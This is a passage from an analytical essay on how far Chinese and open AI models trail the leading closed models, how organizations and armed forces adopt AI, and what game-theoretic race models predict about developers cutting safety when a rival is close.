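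Developers can also tune a model to well-known benchmarks. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored slightly higher than Opus 4.8 on a public science test (91.4 percent to 90.9) and a public mathematics test (98.6 percent to 97.1). But on CAISI's unpublished test, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent, Opus 4.8 61 percent and GPT-5.5 78 percent.

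Tuning probably accounts for part of this, and Epoch AI reports that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks. But GLM-5.2 also trailed Opus 4.8 on a public programming test, scoring 75 percent to Opus 4.8's 87 percent. The public science and mathematics tests may have become too easy to separate strong models.

Every set of benchmarks eventually stops showing how far behind the followers are. On four tests that SemiAnalysis combined into one score, Meta's Llama 2 scored 40 in 2023, compared with 76 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. In December 2024, DeepSeek V3 scored 94 on the same scale and GPT-4o about 96. But three months earlier, OpenAI had released its first reasoning model, o1, which was better at harder problems that those tests didn't cover. Lambert, writing in Interconnects, describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new tasks possible.

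Release dates matter most when the gap is measured on a single day. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported that the model scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index on October 23, three points below the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, and two above GPT-6 Astra. Six weeks later, K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). American companies had released better models in the meantime. Artificial Analysis also changes the tests in its index from time to time, which may explain some of the difference.

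The claim of a record low gap has the same weakness. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported on October 9 that the best Chinese models were only about 3 percent behind, "the lowest on record". The figure comes from Bloomberg Intelligence, which had put the gap at about 15 percent earlier in the year and 9 percent in May. It was measured soon after a follower's launch, the release of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash in September. The record also holds only within Bloomberg's own series, since the same article cites a smaller gap of 2.7 percent in March from Stanford University's AI Index.

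The percentage gap also depends on where the scale starts. On Raschka's index, K3.1 Pro had 337 points in December and the leader had 368, a difference of 8 percent. If Artificial Analysis added 1,000 points to every model's score, the difference would be about 2 percent, but K3.1 Pro would still be the same number of days behind.

Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned on November 27 that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. A week later, Raschka measured a lag of three months. Ahmed's warning could still turn out to be right because it is about the future.

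### Is the gap closing?

Comparing each organization's figures only with its own earlier ones removes some of these differences.

| Measured by | Comparison | Earlier gap | Later gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, many skills | 3 months (January 2023 to October 2025) | 4 months (January to May 2026) |
| CAISI | Chinese and American models, many skills | 8 months (DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026) | 6 months (GLM-5.2, June 2026) |
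| UK AISI | Open and closed models, hacking | 6 to 10 months (January to September 2025) | 4 to 7 months (DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, 2026) |
| Raschka | Open and closed models, on the day the weights came out | 130 days (DeepSeek R1, January 2025) | 64 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026) |

Three of the four gaps narrowed and one widened slightly. This isn't strong evidence of a trend, because CAISI compared only two models two months apart and Raschka only two launches. The six-to-seven-month gap that Epoch AI found for hacking in October is also no smaller than UK AISI's figure from July. The gap clearly shrank from 14 months in May 2024 to about four in January 2025, when R1 came out. Since then it has mostly moved between two and eight months without a clear direction.

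People who expected the gap to close completely have so far been wrong. In *Prediction*, Dborin forecast that a frontier open model would arrive on December 3, 2026. On that day, Raschka found the best open model 93 days behind. In scaling01's trend lines from July, Chinese models overtake American ones in 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never on Epoch AI's.

But scaling01 may have overstated the forward-looking gap. The essay estimated that Moonshot would match Mythos Preview in late December 2026, eight and a half months after Anthropic announced it. It also put Fable 5 within about a point of Mythos Preview. K3.1 Pro is above Fable 5 on Raschka's index, so by that measure Moonshot needed only about six and a half months. This comparison mixes two indexes, and Raschka's was more favorable to K3 than Epoch AI's.

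The premise that leads are short is therefore well supported if "short" means less than a year. Every measurement of models from 2025 and 2026 puts the best followers ten months behind or less. But a few months can mean a large difference in ability. scaling01 notes that the length of software tasks AI models can complete, measured by how long they take a person, doubles about every four months. At that rate, a follower six months behind can handle tasks only about a third as long as the leader can.

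### Catching up cheaply or paying to stand still

A steady gap could mean that following costs little, or that followers have to spend more and more to keep their place. As a rough check, the growth rates used earlier, fivefold a year for the leader's training compute and threefold for better methods, imply that the leader's effective compute grows 15-fold a year. To stay *g* years behind, a follower using the same methods needs 1/15^*g* of the leader's current compute, which is 41 percent for a gap of four months and 21 percent for seven months. If distillation cuts the follower's needs to a quarter, these shares fall to about 10 and 5 percent.

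The follower needs the same share of the leader's compute each year, so its own compute has to grow fivefold a year, as the leader's does. If it stopped adding compute, better methods alone would move it forward each year by only about five months of the leader's progress. A follower that started four months behind would be 11 months behind a year later. Following is much cheaper than leading, but the follower's spending has to grow as fast as the leader's to keep the gap from widening.

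In his Council on Foreign Relations interview, McGuire says he thinks China is managing to stay six to eight months behind by "exploiting every avenue available", and that this is making it more dependent on American technology. The White House says Moonshot trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand.

Followers also have to find the money. According to CAISI, Z.ai's revenue has doubled every year since 2022, but the cost of training a frontier model rises 3.5-fold a year. Investors have so far been willing to make up the difference, and the company's market value rose from $7 billion when it listed its shares in January 2026 to about $65 billion in July. Lambert argues in *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026) that the long-term course of open models depends more on economics than on ability. If investors lost patience with the followers, the gap could start to widen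 within months, however good the followers' researchers were.

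## Whether organizations can use what they acquire

A capability gap of a few months affects national power only if someone uses the models. Building a frontier model and using one require different kinds of organizations, so a country can be good at one and poor at the other. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) ranks the United Arab Emirates first in AI use, with 70.1 percent of its working-age people using AI, though the country has never had a model at the frontier.

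### Building a model and using one

A developer needs researchers who know from experience which experiments fail, engineers who can keep thousands of chips running together, and managers who quickly reassign both to whatever works. A fairly small number of people in one company can do all this. Such companies are well placed by Horowitz's measures of organizational capital, because they experiment constantly and many are young. Anthropic, DeepSeek and Moonshot were all less than six years old in 2026.

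The organizations that use models are mostly older and much larger than those that build them. Suppose an army wants a model to manage its spare parts. Somebody has to get the stock records out of several incompatible databases and decide who may see them. Procurement officers have to buy a product that will be out of date within months, under rules meant for equipment that lasts decades. Staff need training, including on when to distrust the model's output. The army's doctrine, its written guidance on how it operates, has to cover what to do with the model's plans. A commander has to decide whether the model may order parts itself or only suggest orders. If three officers still have to approve every order, the supply chain will stay slow however good the model is.

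Neither a follower nor the leader can get any of this by distilling a model or downloading its weights, so being first to build a model doesn't by itself put a country ahead in using it.

### Ding's case for adoption over invention

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a country's long-term power depends more on its ability to use a technology widely than on inventing it. In *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, his testimony to a US Senate committee, Ding (2023) distinguishes innovation capacity, the ability to produce breakthroughs first, from diffusion capacity, the ability to spread them through the economy.

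The argument depends on AI being a general-purpose technology. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding (2024) lists three features of such technologies: they keep improving, they have uses almost everywhere, and they bring gains only alongside other inventions. Electricity, for example, raised productivity once engineers had improved power generation, factories had changed their layouts and households had appliances to plug in. Thousands of organizations have to make such changes, so the gains come slowly, and they go to the country whose organizations make the most changes. A small difference in growth adds up. If two economies start equal and one grows by 2.5 percent a year and the other by 2 percent, the faster one is about 16 percent larger after 30 years.

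Ding's historical cases follow this pattern. In the late 19th century, Germany made famous breakthroughs in chemistry, but the United States spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through almost every industry and grew faster. In the 1980s, Japan led in consumer electronics, but computers spread more widely through the American economy. Ding credits "skill infrastructure," the schools and training that turn out many competent engineers rather than a few brilliant ones. Examples include night lectures at mechanics' institutes in the First Industrial Revolution and computer science degrees in the computer age.

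Ding compared China's capacities for innovation and diffusion by sorting the indicators in the 2020 Global Innovation Index into those two groups and averaging each country's world rankings within each group. China's average rank for innovation was 13.8, close to the United States' 11.9, but its average rank for diffusion was 47.2, compared with 26.9 for the United States. Ding chose how to sort the indicators, counting the quality of a country's top three universities as innovation, for instance, and links between universities and businesses as diffusion. A different sorting might give a different gap.

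Other evidence points the same way. In 2018, over 85 percent of American firms had adopted cloud computing, more than double the Chinese rate, and firms get much of their AI through the cloud. In 2020 and 2021, 159 American universities employed at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, compared with 29 in China. A 2020 report found that fewer than a tenth of China's small and medium-sized firms had begun using data-based predictions in their work. Ding also blames politics, because censorship is hard to apply to models that will write about anything, and large state-owned companies have hesitated to put their data in the cloud.

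### Does China still adopt more slowly?

Most of these figures date from 2020 or earlier, and the evidence ages quickly. In the same testimony, Ding repeated his claim that China trailed in large language models by "years, not months". By 2026, the measured gap was months. That claim was about building models, so its failure doesn't refute the argument about diffusion, but it is a reason to look for newer figures.

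The gap in cloud use has lasted. DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* cites a Chinese state-backed think tank that puts cloud use at about 28 percent in China and 60 percent in the United States. The American figure is lower than the 2018 figure, so the two sources probably measure different things, but in both, the American rate is more than twice the Chinese one.

China and the United States are much closer in personal use. According to China Innovation Watch, 602 million people in China, or 42.8 percent of the population, had used a generative AI product in the six months to December 2025, up 25 points in a year. An American survey from November 2025 found 54.6 percent of working-age adults using generative AI, up about 10 points. The Chinese percentage includes small children, so the gap among adults is probably smaller than 12 points.

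Microsoft's estimates show a wider gap. THE Journal's *AI Adoption Surging, while Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026) reports them: 26.3 percent of working-age Americans and 15.4 percent of working-age Chinese use generative AI. Microsoft bases these figures on activity on its own software, and Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that this data has limited coverage of parts of China. The Wire China adds that users of open models such as Qwen and DeepSeek are hard to count because they can download and adapt the models.

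The American figures also count slightly against Ding's theory. He thinks the United States is better placed than China to spread AI skills through its economy. Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* reports that the country leads in AI innovation but ranks only 21st in adoption. This is weak evidence because the ranking counts people who open a chatbot, while Ding's theory is about factories and offices.

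Reviewers of Ding's 2024 book raise deeper objections. In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), Daniel Drezner objects that the theory can identify a general-purpose technology only in hindsight. Ding replies that researchers can spot likely ones early by checking how many kinds of patents use a technology's vocabulary. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen want to know in advance which schools and institutions work, rather than infer it from the countries that succeeded. Ding accepts that the book doesn't specify this. Horowitz's critics made nearly the same complaint about organizational capital, and neither he nor Ding has a full answer.

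Drezner also notes that the gains take decades to arrive, longer than politicians plan for. If economic power depends on 20 years of reorganization, a government loses little advantage over its rivals when its companies delay a model's release by three months to test it.

China's government has made AI adoption a national campaign. Sheehan, in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, describes the "AI+" plan of August 2025, which set targets of 70 percent "penetration" of AI devices, agents and applications by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Sheehan says that in such plans the central government announces a priority, and local officials and companies rush to act on it because the officials can expect promotion and the companies can expect subsidies. Much of the money is wasted, but Sheehan, who watched two earlier campaigns up close, believes they sped up the growth of China's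 internet and AI industries.

Sheehan is less sure about this campaign. Local governments are short of cash because they earn less from selling land, and investment in Chinese AI companies fell from about $25 billion in 2021 to $8.6 billion in 2024. Restaurants could easily join an ordering app, but putting a language model into a company's core processes takes skilled staff or specialized start-ups. Sheehan also notes, however, that the richest cities, where the campaign would begin, still have money, and that private investment might recover. Investment in model developers has recovered, as the rise in Z.ai's market value in 2026 shows.

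The campaign is ahead of schedule by the government's own count. Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026) reports that the planning agency puts AI penetration in key industries above 80 percent. Sheehan had warned that targets like these are often too vague to measure, so this figure is weak evidence. A KPMG survey, reported in Xinhua's *Chinese enterprises embrace AI to reshape workplace* (2026), is somewhat better. It found that 81 percent of the Chinese firms surveyed use AI agents in their technology departments, compared with 69 percent worldwide.

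Chinese firms report more trouble getting value out of AI. Deloitte China and the University of Hong Kong surveyed 205 executives for a report covered in Yicai Global's *Half of Chinese Firms' Actual Returns on Using AI Are Below Expectations* (2026). The share of companies using AI in production rose from 56 to 64 percent in a year, but 49 percent said the returns fell short. They mostly expected returns of 10 to 25 percent but more often got less than 10. A Deloitte manager attributed this to many companies adding AI without changing their old processes. Caixin's *AI投入扩大，正反馈却在下降* (2026), on a survey of more than 2,000 industrial firms, reports that investment is growing slowly, smaller firms have made limited progress and positive feedback has declined. PwC (2026) finds that companies can pilot AI easily but have difficulty implementing it fully.

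Western firms have the same trouble. In a 2026 survey of executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, 69 percent of firms used AI, and over 90 percent of those reported no material effect so far on employment or productivity. The diffusion deficit Ding described was probably real in 2020. Newer evidence shows a gap in cloud computing and a shrinking one in personal use, but it doesn't show that Chinese firms are clearly worse than American ones at turning AI into results.

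### What adoption takes and what it costs

The best evidence on which firms adopt AI comes from Denmark. *Who Adopts AI?* (Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues, 2026) uses two national surveys of firms with at least five employees, with 2,326 responses in 2023 and 1,907 in 2024. It links the answers to government registers of each firm's finances and staff in 2022.

About 31 percent of the firms used "core AI", which covers machine learning, language processing, machine vision and voice recognition. Another 23 percent didn't know whether they used it. About half used generative AI in 2024. Pulito and colleagues think this share is higher because employees can just open ChatGPT, while core AI takes deliberate investment. Adoption was often shallow, with about half of the core-AI firms using only one of the four technologies.

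Digital records mattered a great deal. The survey asked how much of a firm's information in six areas, such as finance and production, was digital, and combined the answers into an index. A firm one standard deviation higher on that index was 8 to 10 percentage points more likely to use core AI. A firm with 10 percent more employees was about half a point more likely to use it, which implies a difference of less than four points for a firm twice the size. Firms with more science and engineering graduates were also more likely to use core AI, and firms with more graduates in other subjects were more likely to use generative AI.

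Asked about their concerns, 45 percent of firms named legal issues, 40 percent named inadequate infrastructure, and only 29 percent named the cost of acquiring AI, which is consistent with the low price of running a model. The link between digital records and AI use is only a correlation, however. Firms reported both at the same time, so some may have digitized their records because they wanted AI.

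Danish firms that used core AI were about as old on average (18.1 years) as those that didn't (18.8 years). Horowitz's theory, in which old organizations struggle to adopt, would predict a larger gap. An American study suggests that age becomes a problem after a firm adopts AI.

*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) finds that manufacturers' performance follows a J-curve, falling after they adopt AI and recovering later. The study was done with the Census Bureau and relies mainly on a 2021 survey of factories, which on average had about 170 employees and were 29 years old. It also followed about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012 to 2017.

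In a simple comparison, factories one standard deviation higher on an index of AI use were 1.33 percentage points less productive. That comparison could understate the harm, because the factories that adopt early may be the ones that expect to benefit most. To correct for this, McElheran and colleagues compared factories that reported a shortage of AI skills with those that didn't, assuming that the shortage affects productivity only by changing how much AI a factory uses. This raised the estimated loss to about 60 percentage points. Such a large jump is a reason for caution, and the direction of the effect is more believable than its size. A factory may notice a skills shortage only once its AI project is going badly, and even if the method is sound, the result applies only to factories whose AI use depends on finding skilled staff.

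The losses do look like costs of reorganization. Factories using AI had more half-finished goods waiting on the production line, bought more robots and shed workers. Older businesses suffered most, and about a third of their losses came from letting useful routines lapse, such as tracking performance indicators and production targets. Firms that had adopted AI by 2017 then grew faster until 2021 in revenue, employment and output per worker, though this finding covers only firms that survived.

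All these data predate the spread of generative AI, which is easier to install than a vision system on a factory line. But newer evidence from software, where AI is strongest, also shows organizations turning only part of the gains into finished products. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raising coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. Where both figures apply, each release now involves more than twice as much coding activity as before. People still have to decide what to build, check it and agree to release it. Downloads didn't keep up with releases, so customers may not have wanted the extra software.

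If an established organization needs several years to get past the dip, a rival loses little by receiving the same model six months later. The rival falls behind if it starts reorganizing later or reorganizes badly.

### Armed forces

An army has even less reason than a company to find out quickly whether a new tool works, because it has no competitors taking its customers and may go decades without a major war. Ding says his argument applies less to military power, where being first may matter more. He adds that an army can be first to field an advanced system and still be slow to spread it through its branches.

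In the Texas National Security Review interview *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*, Horowitz, who worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, stresses the importance of trust. Suppose a system that detects missile launches is right 80 percent of the time. Officers who treat it as right 95 percent of the time suffer from automation bias, while those who ignore it because they trust only their own experience make the opposite mistake. An experiment Horowitz ran with Lauren Kahn found that people who knew nothing about AI distrusted it, people who knew a little trusted it too much, and people who knew more judged it better. A short training course could therefore do more harm than no training. Horowitz also expects a gap between junior officers who grew up with AI and senior commanders who didn't but who make the highest-stakes decisions.

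He worries more about autocracies. A ruler who doesn't trust subordinates may like AI because it means relying on fewer people. That could speed up adoption at headquarters, but the same distrust could slow it in the field, since a ruler who won't let a captain make decisions is unlikely to let the captain's AI agent make them.

**China.** State-owned companies and local governments rushed to adopt DeepSeek's models within months of R1's release in January 2025, but Sheehan points to a later assessment that called the adoption "shallow, narrow, and slow". Reuters' *Robot dogs and AI drone swarms* (2025) found a dozen tenders from Chinese military bodies that year that mentioned DeepSeek, and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. It also describes a military vehicle from the state-owned arms company Norinco that runs on DeepSeek and can drive itself on support missions. These tenders and prototypes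 show military interest, but they don't show whether ordinary units can use the technology.

Chinese military writers see many obstacles to using AI. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reviews dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI and war. The writers complained about problems collecting and managing military data, weak sensors and networks, and the difficulty of testing and trusting AI systems. The articles predate R1, but a better language model would solve few of these problems. The writers may exaggerate, since an expert who wants a bigger budget has a reason to describe the army as unprepared.

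**The United States.** The Pentagon has made AI easy for its staff to access. In July 2025, it announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. That December, it opened GenAI.mil, a website meant to give about three million military and civilian staff access to commercial models, starting with Google's Gemini. The service academies have added AI to their courses, according to Horowitz. But access doesn't change procedures, such as who approves an order for spare parts, and Horowitz says the Pentagon "has been slow to scale" uses of AI that have proved effective.

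The Pentagon has also cut itself off from one of the leading developers. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August 2026, a federal court in California ruled that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But on September 25, an appeals court upheld another, made under a different law, by two votes to one. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

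The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about who decides what the model may do, and neither of Horowitz's two requirements explains that. The Pentagon had the money, and it didn't have to retrain an officer corps to keep using Claude. A state that depends on private developers needs their consent as well as their product, a problem that states building dreadnoughts in their own naval dockyards did not have. The damage may be modest, because the Pentagon can buy from OpenAI and Google, whose best models are close to Anthropic's. It would be greater where staff have built their work around Claude and have to start again.

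The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Any company that serves or updates a closed model has some of this ability. A Chinese military unit that has downloaded DeepSeek or Qwen can keep running it even if the developer objects. So the followers' open models, though months behind, may suit an army better in this respect than the leaders' closed ones. But the unit gives up the help of the developer's engineers, which matters if it has few of its own.

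Public evidence doesn't show which of the two armed forces makes better use of AI. Both have bought or downloaded good models, and neither has published much about what changed as a result.

### Could AI agents do the reorganizing?

All of this evidence comes from organizations where people did most of the work of integrating AI. AI agents that can write software and run for hours without help might do much of that work themselves. In the roundtable by Drezner and colleagues, Wei and Solingen ask whether AI differs from earlier technologies because it replaces workers so quickly that it drives its own spread.

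In the spare-parts example, an agent could read the manuals for the old databases, write software to connect them, find the duplicate entries and draft the training course. An organization would then need fewer of the skilled staff and specialized start-ups that Sheehan thinks China lacks. Organizations with the messiest records and the weakest technical departments would gain the most, because they have the most of this work left to do. The diffusion deficit Ding describes would shrink even without reform of schools or training.

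The obstacles that involve authority would remain. An agent can draft a rule that lets it order parts, but a general has to sign it, and a general whose staff would lose their jobs may not want to. In Denmark, an agent could more easily help the 40 percent of firms that worried about infrastructure than the 45 percent that worried about the law. An organization must also give an agent access to its databases before the agent can connect them, so it has to trust the agent before it has any experience of using it. This would be especially hard for an army guarding secrets.

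Some Chinese companies are using AI before they have settled such questions. In a survey that Xinhua describes, 59.7 percent of companies had used "digital employees" to some degree, and 13.4 percent counted them in their formal headcount and set them performance targets. About half had vague rules, or none, on who owns the intellectual property that AI produces.

Agents could also spread through a market without existing companies changing how they work. A new company that relies on agents from its first day has no old routines to replace, and it can take customers from companies that do. Armies and ministries don't face this kind of competition in peacetime, so even very capable agents might transform a country's economy years before they transform its armed forces.

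Several kinds of evidence would show that agents are lowering the barrier. In future Danish surveys, the link between digital records and AI use should weaken as firms with poor records catch up. Older American factories that adopt AI now should lose less than those in the 2021 survey, or recover faster. Software releases and the number of people using them should start to rise in line with coding activity. If these patterns don't change while agents keep improving, the barrier is mostly about people and authority.

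A trial would be more convincing. A government could give the same model to 100 offices with badly kept records. AI agents would integrate it in half of the offices, chosen at random, and the usual staff and contractors would integrate it in the rest. After a year, researchers would compare how long each office took to change its daily work and whether it handled more cases with fewer mistakes. The equivalent for armed forces is an exercise in which units with weak technical support have to act on a model's output under pressure.

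If agents pass such tests, using a frontier model will take little money or reorganization, so by Horowitz's scheme its use should spread fast. A follower a few months behind in models would then be only a little further behind in power, and governments would have more reason to watch each new release closely. If agents fail, the country that reorganizes first could stay ahead for years, even against a rival with equally good models.

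## What models predict about safety when a rival is close

Economists and political scientists have built several mathematical models of races in which haste makes a disaster more likely. The players in these models choose how careful to be, knowing that their rivals face the same choice. The researcher looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only its own. These models can help researchers work out when a close rival makes developers less careful, but they can't measure how dangerous the real race is, because researchers pick most of the numbers. Few of them include a follower that copies the leader, so applying them to distillation or downloaded weights takes some interpretation.

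### The lead and the cost of losing

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced a model, since extended by others, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. Here *e*, called enmity, is how bad it is to lose, ranging from 0, where a team doesn't mind whose AI works, to 1, where a rival's working AI is as bad as a disaster.

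Suppose every team knows how capable the others are, and the leader is ahead of its nearest follower by *D*. If the follower lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*, where *s* is the leader's level of safety. To win instead, the follower has to choose a level just below *s* − *D*, and its AI then works with about that probability. Cutting corners to win is therefore worthwhile if

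*s* − *D* > (1 − *e*)*s*

which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*. A leader that is more careful than this tempts the follower to overtake it, so the leader chooses

*s* = *D*/*e*

or complete safety if *D*/*e* is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result but leave out the algebra.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. If the lead halves to 0.1, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent. The leader still wins but has to take more risk. If enmity also halves, to 0.25, safety returns to 0.4.

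Easy imitation may narrow the lead and also lower enmity, since losing is less bad when the loser can soon have something similar. This is an inference from the model. Armstrong and colleagues don't analyse copying, though they list sharing technologies or discoveries among the ways to reduce enmity. If the inference is right, imitation makes the leader less careful when it shrinks the lead by a larger proportion than it shrinks enmity. For example, if imitation halves the lead but lowers enmity only from 0.5 to 0.4, safety falls from 0.4 to 0.25. If enmity falls to 0.2 instead, safety rises to 0.5.

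The effect of copying also depends on when it happens. A follower narrows the lead if it hires the leader's engineers or steals its research during the race, and it has less to fear from losing if it can count on copying the finished system. A single frontier model release can have both effects, because it ends one contest and gives followers a start on the next. But enmity covers more than lost sales, and a government that fears domination by a rival may be just as afraid even if it expects to have a similar model a few months later.

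When more teams compete, the top two are usually closer together. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum. If the maximum is 1 and enmity is 0.5, the smaller lead raises the average disaster risk in their formula from 42 percent with two teams to 67 percent with five.

They also find, to their surprise, that the race is safest when no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, qualify this by adding luck. In their version, a player with performance *k*₁ (its capability minus its safety) beats one with performance *k*₂ with probability

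e^(*m**k*₁) ÷ (e^(*m**k*₁) + e^(*m**k*₂))

Here *e* is the constant 2.718 (approximately), and *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. If one player is ahead by 0.2, it wins 73 percent of the time when *m* is 5 and almost always when *m* is 50.

Races are usually more dangerous when a small lead is enough to win. When rivals learn each other's capabilities, they relax if they are far apart and cut corners on safety if they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the second effect is larger only when a small lead is enough to win. Otherwise, it is safer for rivals to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own. So public benchmark scores, which show roughly who is ahead, don't necessarily make the race more dangerous.

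### Followers that gamble and followers that wait

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, when capabilities are public, the follower never wins and so never causes the disaster. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper, models a race in which the follower can win from behind. Two states compete to deploy a risky technology, such as an AI weapon. In each round, a state has some chance of moving up to the next of three levels of knowledge, so a follower can catch up by luck. A state can deploy the strongest version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. The strongest version is more likely to win and more likely to cause a disaster. At the top level of knowledge, a state can deploy without risk. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by *e*, which is less than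 1.

In this model, a follower one step behind can be more dangerous than one that has caught up. In one illustration, a follower at the lowest level runs an 11 percent risk of disaster each time it deploys its best version. Once it reaches the second level, it can get the same performance with a 1 percent risk. If it badly wants to win, it accepts the higher risk while it is behind and becomes more careful when it catches up.

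The follower deploys before catching up only if enmity is high and its weaker technology has a reasonable chance of winning. If either is low, the follower waits until it has caught up. Both states may then deploy the weaker version, so the risk is greater when they are tied than when one is ahead. If enmity and the chance of winning are both low enough, neither state deploys anything until it is safe.

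A short calculation shows where that last case ends. Two tied states that both wait have even chances of losing, so each expects to lose *e*/2. Suppose one attempt with the safer version ends the race, through victory or disaster, with probability *p*, and causes a disaster with probability *d*. An attempt is better than waiting if *d* is less than *p* × *e*/2. With *d* at 0.01 and *p* at 0.1, a state takes the risk once *e* is above 0.2. Stafford and colleagues derive the same threshold. They study only the safest equilibrium for each set of conditions, so real states could do worse.

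In the model, spreading safety research can also raise the overall risk, because making a technology somewhat safer can lead a state to use it when it would otherwise have held back. In one example with enmity at 0.3, a follower deploys its best version if the risk is below about 17 percent per attempt and holds back if it is slightly higher. Stafford and colleagues suggest that it is sometimes better to share safety research only once it has made a large difference.

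They also consider a world in which great powers can't keep secrets from each other. Hostile states with equal knowledge would take fewer risks than if one were behind. But openness would also let states that were too far behind to compete join the race, "potentially increasing risk dramatically". The model may not cover a company that downloads weights, because the company can deploy something more capable than it knows how to build without gaining the understanding that makes a follower safer as it catches up.

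Companies may also hold back to let a rival make the first mistake. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms, each with an AI product that may be unsafe. Each firm can deploy its product now, or test it privately and decide later. A safe product earns a profit of 1 per period if the firm has the market to itself. An unsafe one costs the firm a liability *L*, and the firm then withdraws it. If only one firm deploys early and its product is safe, it keeps a share *k* of the market, more than half, when the other firm enters.

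The simplest case has perfect private tests, so the firms learn nothing extra by deploying early. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a product is unsafe, and *L* is 4.5. Deploying immediately then loses 0.1 on average (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4.5), and the firms would earn most together by waiting. But each is tempted by the larger market share that comes from being first. If the two periods count equally, this temptation is worth

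(probability that both products are safe) × (*k* − 0.5)

If the correlation between the two products' risks is 0.5, both are safe with probability 0.72. The table shows what happens as the early firm's market share falls.

| Early firm's later market share | Gain from being first | What the firms do |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.144 | Both deploy early |
| 60% | 0.072 | Both deploy early or both wait, depending on what each expects |
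| 55% | 0.036 | Both wait |

The gain must exceed the full expected loss of 0.1 for early deployment to be the only outcome. If the gain is between 0.05 and 0.1, a firm deploys early only if it expects its rival to do so. Choi and colleagues call this fear of missing out.

Easier copying should reduce the early firm's lasting advantage and so make waiting more attractive. But copying can also give two products the same flaws, which makes their risks more correlated. Both products are then more likely to be safe and compete later, so entering first is worth more. That effect is small in this example, where going from unrelated risks to identical ones raises the gain from entering first by a quarter, while cutting the early firm's share from 70 to 60 percent halves it. Choi and colleagues suggest reducing both first-mover advantages and the similarity between products.

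Firms behave differently when private tests are imperfect and the two products have identical flaws, because each firm can then learn from the other's experience whether its own product is safe. Suppose the tests catch 80 percent of unsafe products, *L* is 4 and the early firm would keep 55 percent of the market. If the chance that the products are unsafe is 21 percent, both firms deploy early. At 23 percent, one deploys early and the other watches. At 26 percent, neither deploys early, although doing so would give them a higher joint profit until the chance reaches about 28 percent.

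This second kind of distortion costs the firms money but may benefit everyone else. When the harm to society is large, Choi and colleagues generally find that it is best if no firm deploys early. Their model also assumes that a firm can stop the damage by withdrawing an unsafe product, which a developer can't do once it has published an AI system's weights.

### More racers and shared harm

Cheap copying may also let more companies join the race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety while competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). In the model, when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of it goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it arrives.

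Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they expect building AGI to do them more harm than good. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win. Suppose, with invented numbers, that winning is worth 100 if there is no catastrophe, every firm loses 200 if there is one, and the chance of catastrophe is 40 percent whoever wins. The winner can expect −20 and a loser −80, so each firm would rather win than lose, even though all of them would prefer that nobody built AGI.

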